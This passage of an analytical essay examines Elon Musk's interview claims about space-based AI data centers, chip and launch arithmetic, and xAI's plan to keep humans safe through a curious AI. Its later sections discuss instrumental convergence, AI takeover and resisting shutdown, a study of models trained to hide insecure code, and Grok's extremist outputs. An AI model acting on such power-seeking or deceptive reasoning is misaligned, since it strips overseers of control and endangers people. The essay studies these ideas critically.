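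Mowshowitz also makes the plan sound stranger than it was by writing that Musk would do all this with 20 to 30 Starships. In Collison's transcript, Musk gives that number when Patel asks how many ships are needed for 10,000 flights a year, which would carry about 100 gigawatts. A few hundred gigawatts would take several times as many ships.

The two halves of the forecast may not fit together either. Patel put all the AI computing in the world at 20–25 gigawatts, which a few hundred gigawatts would far exceed. But on SemiAnalysis's optimistic count, data centers outside China could reach 338 gigawatts by 2030, and if most of that ran AI, launching a few hundred a year might not be enough to exceed the total on Earth. Chip supply is also a problem. If the world doubled its output of AI chips every year, each year's output would roughly equal everything made before it, so SpaceX would have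 to launch nearly all of that year's chips to match the earlier total.

### Ten thousand flights a year

At Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh a million tons. Starships carrying 100 tons each would need 10,000 flights to launch them. The table shows the same calculation for larger goals, using Musk's assumption that each ship can fly every 30 hours.

| Launched per year | Mass | Flights | Time between launches | Ships needed |
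|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 1 million tons | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 35 |
| 300 gigawatts | 3 million tons | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 103 |
| 1 terawatt | 10 million tons | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 343 |

Musk's estimate of the fleet size is slightly low but reasonable. Thirty ships flying every 30 hours make 8,760 flights a year, and he added that SpaceX would build more than 30. He chose 30 hours because the Earth turns beneath an orbiting ship, which has to wait until its path passes over the launch site again.

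When Patel pointed out that this meant a launch every hour, Musk said airlines manage far more flights than that. "There's a lot of airports," Patel replied. If each launch pad could handle one flight a day, SpaceX would need about 27 pads for 100 gigawatts a year and more than 80 for 300. Heavier satellites would require more flights. At 30 kilowatts per ton, which is closer to independent estimates for early designs, 100 gigawatts would take 33,000 flights.

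His remark about fuel holds up. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tons of liquid methane, so 100,000 flights a year would burn about 100 million tons, around a quarter of the liquefied natural gas now traded internationally each year. At 10,000 flights a year, methane supply would not be a serious obstacle.

Musk's forecast would require far more satellites than SpaceX has applied to operate. In January 2026 the company asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites. If each supplied 120 kilowatts, a little less than the planned AI1 satellite, the constellation would total 120 gigawatts. At the rate Musk forecasts, SpaceX would launch that much capacity in a few months. At 300 gigawatts a year, it would launch 2.5 million such satellites annually, and since each lasts about five years, it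 would eventually have more than 12 million in orbit.

### What Starship has done so far

Starship has made progress since the interview. It first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, according to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The next flight, on 13 November, released 26 Starlink satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. After 22 hours the ship flew back to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms, as Dunn (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*. It was the first Starship to return from space to its tower.

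SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. The engine burn meant to bring it back ended early because too little fuel was left, and the guidance system steered it offshore, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). SpaceX was still looking for the underlying cause.

The catch demonstrated recovery but not reuse, although SpaceX officials told Dunn that it demonstrated Starship's full reusability. SpaceX has caught three boosters of an early version and flown two of them again, after about four and seven months. It has not yet recovered a booster of the current version or flown any ship twice. Musk's schedule allows 30 hours from one launch to the next, and a flight as long as November's would leave eight hours to inspect, load and refuel the ship.

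SpaceX plans to launch the 16th Starship flight on 16 December at the earliest. That would be 33 days after the previous flight, the shortest gap so far, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). The flight will use a new ship and be the fifth of the current Starship version, according to *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026). All five would fall in 2026.

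Taking Starship from five flights a year to 10,000 would be a 2,000-fold increase, and reaching 30,000 would be a 6,000-fold increase. SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, went from about 25 flights in 2020 to about 165 in 2025, a six- to seven-fold increase, and no rocket has ever grown faster at that scale. Musk can fairly answer that Falcon 9 is a poor guide because each flight needs a new upper stage, and that a fleet of ships that could fly again within a day could grow much faster. But Starship would first have to achieve that turnaround, then sustain it from dozens of pads.

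### A hundred million chips

Musk measures chips by the reticle, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimeters. He assumes that a chip of that size uses a kilowatt, so it would take 100 million of them to use 100 gigawatts. His assumption is sound, because the 16-GPU cluster that SemiAnalysis priced draws 0.95 kilowatts per chip (30.5 kilowatts in total, with two full-size chips in each GPU).

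Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 millimeters across. About 60 full-size chips fit on one after allowing for waste at the curved edge. Making a hundred million chips a year therefore takes 1.7 million wafers, or 140,000 a month, if every chip works. If 70% work, it takes about 200,000 a month.

Patel suggested "millions of wafers a month", and Musk agreed that it "could be north of a million or something". Either figure is at least five times too high for 100 gigawatts. Patel had assumed dozens of chips per wafer, which gives around two million wafers a year, so he probably confused years with months. A million wafers a month would supply about 500 gigawatts a year, so Musk's figure fits his five-year forecast better than the 100 gigawatts they were discussing.

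Even 200,000 wafers a month is more than TSMC's 3-nanometer production line makes. That line produces very roughly 150,000, and Nvidia, Apple and others already compete for them. Three hundred gigawatts would take about four such lines, not counting the ordinary processors and network chips that each satellite also needs.

### Memory and the machines from ASML

"I'd say my biggest concern actually is memory," Musk told his interviewers, and the arithmetic supports him. An AI chip constantly reads the model's parameters, so it needs stacks of very fast memory beside it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes in 96 memory chips, or 48 for each full-size logic chip. If a wafer yields around 370 working memory chips, 100 gigawatts would take more than a million memory wafers a month, about half of what the world's memory makers produce. Patel's figure is therefore about right, but for memory, which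 Musk mentioned as an extra.

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of this memory. Musk says he has offered to buy the output of any new factories that Samsung and Micron build. Such companies hesitate to expand because they would rather miss some sales than own an empty factory. Musk said that people who have spent decades in the memory industry have seen it boom and crash about ten times, and that each crash left them struggling to avoid bankruptcy.

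SpaceX could reduce the problem by designing chips that need less memory or a cheaper kind. This would suit small models better than the largest ones, which need a lot of memory to store their parameters.

The other obstacle is the supply of lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Each machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, which ASML's suppliers must polish to within a fraction of a nanometer. The machine must also align each printed layer with the one below just as precisely, on thousands of wafers a day. ASML took about two decades to turn the idea into a product, and it relies on specialist suppliers who would be as hard to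 copy as ASML itself.

Collison asked whether China's failure to match TSMC gave Musk pause. Musk replied that China's real problem was that it had not replicated ASML, whose best machines it cannot buy. That explains China's position well, but it also counts against the idea that copying ASML would be quick, since China has plenty of engineers and strong reason to try.

Asked whether he would make the chipmaking machines himself, Musk said, "I don't know yet." Mowshowitz wrongly implies that Musk said he would copy ASML. Musk plans to buy equipment from existing suppliers, use it in unconventional ways and later modify it to run faster, much as The Boring Company started with a tunneling machine it had bought. He also wants to begin with a small factory and make his mistakes there, and he conceded that "we could just flounder in failure".

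Buying machines may not be enough. If each logic wafer passes through an extreme ultraviolet machine 20 times, and a machine can do 50,000 passes a month, then 100 gigawatts of logic chips a year would occupy 80 machines, and a terawatt would occupy 800. ASML delivers about 50 a year to all its customers. At the larger scale, Musk would need ASML to expand enormously or a way to get far more output from each machine.

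### TeraFab

Musk plans to address these shortages with TeraFab, a factory that would make logic chips and memory and package them together. At the time of the interview, it was an idea he had "mentioned publicly". *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) reports that by August 2026 SpaceX and Tesla had unveiled it as a $16.8 billion project to supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Musk said it would be the largest building in the world, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reports that by September workers had poured concrete foundations at the Texas site.

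In October, Musk told investors that TeraFab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, as Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Reuters also reported that the eventual goal is a terawatt of computing power a year, on a schedule that Musk called "very aggressive".

Musk had given Patel and Collison a good reason to doubt that date. He said that TSMC and Samsung, which have done it many times, take five years to get from the start of construction to high-volume production with few defects. Five years from mid-2026 is mid-2031, which is after the deadline for his forecast. TeraFab aims to do it in just over two years, with a company that has never run a chip factory.

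The initial investment of $16.8 billion also looks too small to supply 300 gigawatts a year. TSMC has committed $165 billion to its site in Arizona, mainly for six factories and two packaging plants. At similar prices, $16.8 billion would pay for perhaps one modern factory, but 300 gigawatts a year would need 600,000 logic wafers a month and several million memory wafers. Until TeraFab works, SpaceX has to buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, and Musk said he had already booked all the capacity he could get.

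Solar cells should be the easiest part to supply. SpaceX and Tesla's planned output would more than cover 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, or 200 if Musk meant 100 gigawatts of cells for each company. The two companies are starting from very little, but Chinese manufacturers already make well over 500 gigawatts of cells a year, and making cells is much simpler than making chips.

A few hundred gigawatts a year by February 2031 therefore looks very unlikely, mainly because of chips and memory. Even if Starship performed as well as Musk hopes, there would be too little hardware for it to launch. The traders who gave a 19% chance of a single gigawatt in orbit by the end of 2031 would presumably give this forecast much lower odds. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a few gigawatts a year by then, which would still be a remarkable achievement.

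### A millionth of the Sun

Musk's longer-term argument is that a civilization that wants much more energy has to go into space, because the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. That fraction is correct. He said that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy would give about 100,000 times as much electricity as humanity now generates, "give or take an order of magnitude".

Musk's figure of 100,000 is too low by a factor of about 1,000. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth of its output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 × 10¹² watts. A millionth of the Sun's output is therefore about 110 million times the world's electricity generation. Musk's figure would be right for a billionth of the Sun's output, which is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

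The mistake doesn't weaken Musk's case that space offers far more energy, but it does put the goal much further away than he made it sound. If SpaceX launched a terawatt of solar satellites every year and none ever wore out, it would take 380 million years to collect a millionth of the Sun's energy. At a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year, which Musk thinks possible from the Moon, it would take 380,000 years.

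### Satellites from the Moon

To go beyond a terawatt a year, Musk wants to make satellites on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, a long track whose electromagnets accelerate a payload until it flies off the end. He said that lunar soil is about 20% silicon, which factories could turn into solar cells, and that the Moon has plenty of aluminum for radiators. The chips are light enough to send from Earth at first. He imagines the track launching a billion or ten billion tons of satellites a year into deep space, one after another, at 2.5 kilometers per second.

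The physics of launching satellites from the Moon is sound. Escaping the Moon takes about 2.4 kilometers per second, and there is no air to slow the payload down. The launch needs about 3 megajoules per kilogram, which a satellite at Musk's target of 100 watts per kilogram would generate in under nine hours. At 100 times Earth's gravity, a track of a little over three kilometers would be long enough, though the satellites would have to survive that acceleration. Musk's numbers are also consistent, since ten billion tons at 100 kilowatts per ton is one petawatt.

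Ten billion tons a year is about five times the world's steel production, and all the mines, refineries and factories needed to supply the mass driver would have to be on the Moon. NASA is paying SpaceX to land astronauts there later this decade, according to Dunn, and hopes to follow with a permanent base. Musk gave no date for the mass driver, so it is better to treat it as an ambition than as a forecast.

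Mowshowitz was less worried about feasibility than about Musk's inspiration. When Collison asked if the idea came from science fiction, Musk named Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which lunar colonists use such a launcher to bombard the Earth. Collison said this was perhaps not the greatest precedent. Musk said the colonists used it to "assert their independence" and "lobbed things until Earth government agreed."

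Mowshowitz had thought of the novel as soon as he heard about the plan, and asked Claude what a mass driver would mean militarily. Claude told him it probably wouldn't accomplish anything, because of physics. Mowshowitz had not expected Musk to bring up the bombardment himself, and concludes sarcastically that there is "nothing to worry about." The commenter who saw Musk taking over every bottleneck went much further, calling it a "God Emperor plan" announced on camera, with projectiles nobody could intercept.

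Claude's answer is right about a small launcher. An object falling from the Moon reaches the Earth at about 11 kilometers per second, with roughly 14 times the energy of its weight in TNT. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take a solid rock of about 1,000 tons, and a lightweight satellite would break up in the atmosphere. But the risk is harder to dismiss at the scale Musk described. A billion tons a year is 1,000 tons every half minute, and a launcher with that much power could be rebuilt to throw heavier objects.

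The launcher would still be a clumsy weapon. Its projectiles would take days to arrive and need guidance to hit a specific place. The launcher itself would be a fixed target several kilometers long. China has landed several probes on the Moon, and other American rockets can get there too, so the commenter was wrong to assume that only Musk's rockets could reach it.

Heinlein's rebels were also colonists who grew their own food and wanted to govern themselves. Musk's launcher would depend on Earth for chips and for customers to pay for the computing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the United States to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, and forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. But the government relies on SpaceX to get its astronauts to the Moon, so enforcing the treaty against the company could be awkward.

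## Whether an AI that seeks to understand the universe would keep humans

Musk has long promoted a colony on Mars as a way for civilization to survive a disaster on Earth. Patel asked how that would help against a hostile AI, since Grok would be on the ship too. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about. He wants intelligence and consciousness to spread. He called himself "very pro-human" but expects humans to end up with less than 1% of all intelligence.

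Musk hopes to keep humans "along for the ride" by giving AI the right goal, which he takes from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He has held roughly this view since he launched xAI in 2023. Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quotes him predicting that a "maximally curious" AI would favor humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

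### Musk's argument

Put in order, the argument he gave his interviewers runs as follows.

1. A mind can't understand the universe unless it exists, and understanding takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. An AI with this goal would therefore spread intelligence, in many different forms.
2. An AI trying to understand the universe would be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go.
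3. Humans are more interesting than rocks. Wiping them out would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the information associated with humanity.
4. An AI that keeps to xAI's mission would therefore preserve humanity and help it expand.

Musk acknowledged that this argument is uncertain, telling Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and conceding that Grok might not keep to its mission. Whether xAI could give Grok the goal of understanding the universe, for instance by training it to seek the truth, is a separate problem. Even if xAI succeeded, humans would be safe only if the rest of the argument is correct.

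Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but made protected zones for them instead. He had used the same comparison as a warning in an earlier interview, reported in Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said then that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into a very small habitat, which is why so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left.

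Both descriptions of the chimpanzees are accurate. They suggest that humans might survive in small numbers, in places that others set aside for them. But curiosity doesn't explain the reserves very well. People protect chimpanzees mostly because they like them or think it would be wrong to wipe them out. People have also put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity, and the US government supported medical experiments on them there until 2015. Alexander makes the same point about fruit flies, which many scientists are curious about and which are usually harmed as a result.

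### Understanding without humans

Mowshowitz asks who must understand the universe. If it has to be humans, then they must survive, but only because the goal already includes them. AI could do it without humans if any mind will do. He adds that appealing to consciousness doesn't help the case for keeping humans, because Musk expects AI to be conscious as well as more intelligent.

Musk was less sure of this than Mowshowitz suggests. He called consciousness "more of a debatable thing", so he could reply that, if understanding requires consciousness, an AI unsure whether it was conscious might keep some conscious beings in case it was not. But it would need only a few, and they would not have to be free or happy.

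The claim about curiosity depends on what counts as understanding. Mowshowitz points out that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI trying to leave as few questions unanswered as possible could remove whatever the questions are about instead of finding the answers. Alexander imagines an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate.

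xAI could instead reward the AI for learning new things. The AI would then have no reason to empty the solar system, but it would be drawn to whatever is hardest to predict. By some mathematical definitions, Alexander notes, random noise is more complex than humans. Researchers have seen a small version of this problem. They rewarded software agents for finding surprises in a maze, and when they added a television that showed unpredictable images, the agents stopped to watch it. Musk needs a definition of curiosity under which humans living their own lives are more rewarding than either emptiness or noise, and he didn't give one.

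### Humans against every alternative

When Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk said, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Mowshowitz replies that an AI pursuing a goal as far as it can would compare keeping humans with everything else it could do with the same energy.

Suppose an AI controls 100 units of matter and energy and wants to learn as much as possible. Each unit left as rock yields 1 point of learning, each unit that supports humans living as they please yields 10, and each unit spent on minds the AI designs for study yields 50. These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice.

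| What the AI does with all 100 units | Points |
|---|---|
| Leaves them as rock | 100 |
| Supports humans | 1,000 |
| Builds minds designed for study | 5,000 |

In this example, humans are ten times as interesting as rocks, but the AI still gives them nothing, because each unit it moved from the designed minds to humans would lower its score by 40 points. Musk is right only if the AI couldn't build anything more interesting than people.

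Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would not be interesting, because variety matters as well as quantity. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Mowshowitz makes the same point, and thinks Musk is in effect claiming that humans are special in some spiritual way.

Variety does help Musk's case, though. If the AI learns less from each extra unit of the same thing, it will spread its resources around. One simple model assumes that it learns aᵢ ln xᵢ from spending xᵢ units on kind i, where aᵢ measures how interesting that kind is and ln is the natural logarithm. The best way to divide a budget B among n kinds is then

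xᵢ = B · aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

With a million kinds of robot, each as interesting as humanity, humans would get about a millionth of the budget. If the budget were all the Sun's energy, that share would be about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But this model favors Musk's argument, because it makes the first tiny share of anything so valuable that the AI never abandons a kind completely. Under a less extreme rule, humans would get nothing if the AI learned less from the first unit it spent on them than from another unit spent elsewhere.

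A share of the budget also doesn't guarantee a good life. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy a world that an AI had arranged to make them as interesting as possible. Alexander suggests that the AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, as a control group. He writes that scientists have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

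Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that it would be curious. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that chess programs win without feeling dedicated, and that a superintelligence could likewise investigate the world without feeling fascinated by it. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that even an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths.

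### Why different goals lead to the same behavior

Mowshowitz also says that Musk has to explain why his plan "works better than instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he described tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them.

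His example, in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because these let it play more or better. It will do this even if nobody programs it to dislike people, because its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts.

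The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five means that would help achieve a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A superintelligence without rivals might never have enough resources. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from the rest of the cosmos to build computers to plan for the planet and defenses to protect it.

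Musk relies on the same reasoning when he says that you can't understand the universe if you don't exist. This gives the AI a reason to survive, and so a reason to stop people from turning it off or changing its goal. More matter and energy would always help too, because the AI could use them to build more computers and larger instruments. Alexander jokes that it would end up taking the Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator. Humans would be a possible threat to such an AI and a supply of atoms, as well as something to study. Musk considers only the last of these.

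Bostrom warns against relying on an AI's instrumental reasons to keep people safe. An AI that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as something else serves the goal better. Musk's plan relies on such a reason, since the AI would keep humans for what it can learn from them. It would no longer have that reason if it learned enough or found a better source.

Philosophers disagree about how much danger follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, or without pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks an AI could have similar scruples. To illustrate, he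 told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds.

A chatbot's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would behave. But Thorstad's objection does weaken Mowshowitz's case, because Grok is also a language model trained on human writing and may never become a single-minded maximizer. The objection does less to support Musk, who wants to derive the AI's concern for humans from its curiosity. If Grok spared people because it had absorbed ordinary morality, xAI's mission would add little to their protection.

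Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He shows that power is useful for most possible goals, if the agent always chooses what it expects to serve its goal best. But he also shows that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goal, so the thesis may not predict much. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the position Musk expects AI to be in.

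Mowshowitz guesses that Musk has bad intuitions about goals, especially because he is used to treating them as tools and rules of thumb for moving towards a target. A rough goal can work well enough for people because they have other values, so an engineer who wants to understand the universe doesn't need to be told not to harm people for research. Musk did say he would also tell Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and remind it to expand human consciousness. Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious", but an AI that cared about humans directly would be safer than one that only found them interesting.

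### What would make humans worth keeping

The best reply for Musk is that an AI would give up little by keeping humans and could not replace them once they were gone. The Earth gets less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could capture all the rest would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth's share too. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also expects that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion only slightly.

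Yudkowsky gives the figure for sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue against this reply. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, he writes, and Arnault won't send you that just because he can afford it. That is a good answer to anyone who argues only that sparing Earth would take little sunlight. But Arnault would pay $77.18 for something he wanted, and a curious AI might want humans. As far as anyone knows, human history has happened only once. An AI that destroyed humanity could not get it back, so an AI even slightly unsure what it would later want to study would have a reason to wait.

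In the example with 100 units, suppose the first unit spent on humans is worth 200 points because nothing else can provide that information. Further units are worth 10 each, as before. The AI now does best by spending one unit on humans and 99 on its designed minds, which earns 5,150 points instead of 5,000. Humans survive, but the AI has no reason to give them a second unit. This reply therefore gives the AI a reason to keep only a sample of humans, whereas Musk wanted to show that it would help human civilization expand.

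The sample may not have to be alive. If a detailed record of humanity used almost no resources and was worth 180 points, the AI could keep the record, use all 100 units for other minds and score 5,180. It would keep living people only if they were worth at least 50 points more than the record, because the unit they use could add 50 points if it went to other minds.

Musk can answer that a record shows only the past, and he said that the AI would no longer see "how humanity might evolve". Alexander expects an AI to solve this by scanning people and running simulations of them that use few resources. Rough simulations might miss what makes human history hard to predict, while accurate ones might contain conscious people, whose lives would depend on what the AI was testing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps brains in amber or digital files and occasionally runs copies of people,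 and they regard most such endings as unhappy. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

The small amount of resources needed to keep humans matters most once an AI holds full power, which is the case Greenblatt's estimate covers. Before that, people could still turn the AI off or build a rival, so it would have a stronger reason to act against them.

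In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans with horses, which people no longer need but still keep because they like them. That affection has kept the species alive, but the number of horses and mules in the United States still fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Soares thinks an AI that enjoyed having humans around would be safe, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

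### Control and the proposed ban

Musk doesn't expect people to keep enough control over AI to correct a bad outcome. He told the interviewers that AI might exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in five or six years. Once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish to assume" that anyone could keep control. Mowshowitz gives him a lot of credit for admitting this but points out that Musk still plans to build such an AI.

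Greater intelligence doesn't always mean control. Parents are far more capable than their baby, but they arrange their lives around it because they love it. Musk recognizes that the outcome would depend on the AI's values, but that makes choosing its goal much riskier, because nobody could change the goal afterwards.

For this reason Alexander wanted Musk to start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it began cutting people open, he could tell it to stop. An AI built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey. But an obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, and Alexander appreciated that Musk didn't want to be a dictator. The AI might also stop obeying once it became intelligent enough, as Musk's view of control would lead him to expect.

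Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, thinks people can do more than hope that AI will find them worth keeping. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, he says they can "do the obvious thing" and call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. The post acknowledges that a ban is not the default outcome, but says that people can make it more likely by contacting their representatives and writing op-eds, and that they have no better option.

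Musk once supported a milder version of this idea. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he launched xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic.

A ban would require rival governments to agree and to catch anyone who cheated. Getting the United States and China to agree would be the harder part, since the world's dependence on ASML's machines for advanced chips would make cheating difficult. Musk's plan also looks unlikely to work, because it depends on choosing the right goal on the first attempt for a system that nobody could then correct. If negotiations for a ban failed, people could try again, as long as nobody had built a superintelligence in the meantime.

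### The Culture

Musk said the closest thing to a good future is probably the Culture, a civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels run by hugely intelligent AIs called Minds. Its human citizens have everything they need. Mowshowitz replies that the Culture is "not an equilibrium", presumably because nothing would force the Minds to keep looking after people. He also finds it dystopian, even by Musk's standards, because almost all the humans lead irrelevant lives and reliably choose to die after "not that long".

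His last point is unfair to Banks, whose humans typically live for 350 to 400 years. The novels don't support Musk's plan either. The Culture deliberately gives its AIs values that favor people, so the Minds don't keep humans merely as a source of information. When someone in Banks's universe makes an AI without any such bias, it soon abandons the physical world.

### Simulation theory

Musk also told Patel that if we live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it will stop running simulations that become boring. Only interesting ones survive, he argues, so the most interesting outcome is the most likely. He thinks the simulators particularly like irony, and offered the names of AI companies as evidence: OpenAI is closed, Stability AI is unstable, and Anthropic may turn out to be misanthropic. He chose the name X partly because nobody can reverse its meaning.

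Mowshowitz answers that people should act as if they were not in a simulation, because most of the value of their decisions comes from the possibility that the world is real. If you are 99% sure that you live in a simulation, but your choices would matter a million times more if you didn't, the 1% chance that the world is real should weigh about 10,000 times as much in your decision as the 99% chance that it isn't. You can't choose one action for the real world and another for the simulations, because any simulated copies of you will reason the same way and make the same choice. The argument fails if simulated lives matter as much as real ones and vastly outnumber them, but Mowshowitz thinks it would take a lot to outweigh it.

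Musk's simulation theory also suggests a problem with his alignment plan. He assumes that intelligent beings end a simulation when it stops interesting them, and says that people already do this with their own simulations. An AI that kept humans because they were interesting would have the same reason to get rid of them if they became boring.

### Askell and the stake in the future

Musk's calm about a mostly non-human future is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Amanda Askell lacks a stake in what happens because she has no children. Mowshowitz thinks Musk would still prefer humans to survive, and so doesn't want AI to replace them. But he writes that Musk is "not all that torn up about it", which makes the attack on Askell "even more unhinged".

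The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Musk could say that he is predicting a mostly artificial future, not hoping for one, and that parents try harder to make it go well. But if having children gives someone a stake in the future, Musk, who has more than a dozen, has a larger stake than almost anybody. He should worry more than Askell about a world where his children survive only if an AI finds them interesting.

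The exchange was also about who should write an AI's values. Askell is the architect of the constitution that sets out Claude's values, and her former husband, the philosopher William MacAskill, had offered to help write one for Grok. Musk replied that hypocrites should not write constitutions, and called MacAskill one for warning about falling birth rates without having children. Askell says she treats her own political views as a possible source of bias and doesn't think it would be appropriate to train models to adopt them. That partly answers Musk's question about whose morality an AI should have, though somebody still has to choose the rest of its values. Musk can't avoid that choice by making an AI curious because, as Alexander told him in 2023, he would still be deciding what its goal should be.

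## Whether truth-seeking and debugging would make Grok safe

Curiosity could protect people only if Grok had the goal xAI chose for it, so Patel asked how xAI would make sure Grok stuck to its mission. Musk answered that Grok has to seek the truth, because a deluded mind will only think it understands the universe. He wants Grok to say things that are "correct, not politically correct", to start from axioms that are close to true and don't contradict each other, and to draw only the conclusions that follow.

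Musk expects truth-seeking to make Grok safer as well as smarter. He says that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could make it "go insane and do terrible things". Discovery also requires getting things right, he says, because a rocket with a design mistake blows up. He argues that future AI will learn mostly by testing its ideas in the real world, and that physics is "the one thing you can't fool".

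Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean both accuracy and honesty. An AI is accurate if its beliefs match the world, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Accurate beliefs help an AI design rockets, but they also help a con artist deceive his victims, so accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty. Neither accuracy nor honesty makes an AI care what happens to people.

His warning about insanity has some experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant adds security holes to a program without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were disturbing, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect vanished when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the deception seems to have caused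 the disturbing answers.

That experiment had nothing to do with political correctness. xAI did try to remove political correctness from Grok in July 2025, with an update telling Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people. Grok soon praised Hitler on X and called itself MechaHitler. xAI apologized and blamed instructions in the update that had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

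### Von Braun and Heisenberg

Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics, yet nobody would want them to become more powerful. Musk replied that the physicists had to be truth-seeking to make things work, and that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He cited Wernher von Braun, who developed the V-2 missile for Germany and later the Saturn V moon rocket for NASA. Musk said the Nazis put von Braun on death row for saying that he only wanted to go to the Moon, then spared him at the last minute because he was their best rocket engineer.

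The Gestapo did arrest von Braun, in March 1944, and held him for about two weeks. An informer had reported that he and two colleagues said they would rather be building a spaceship and thought the war was going badly. The accusations could have led to his execution, but no court tried or sentenced him, so he was never on death row. Walter Dornberger, the general who oversaw the missile program, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, won his release by arguing that the V-2 depended on him. Musk has that part roughly right. The historian Michael Neufeld, in his biography *Von Braun* (2007), links the arrest to a power struggle in which Heinrich Himmler wanted the SS to control the missile program. Von Braun had recently turned down an approach from Himmler.

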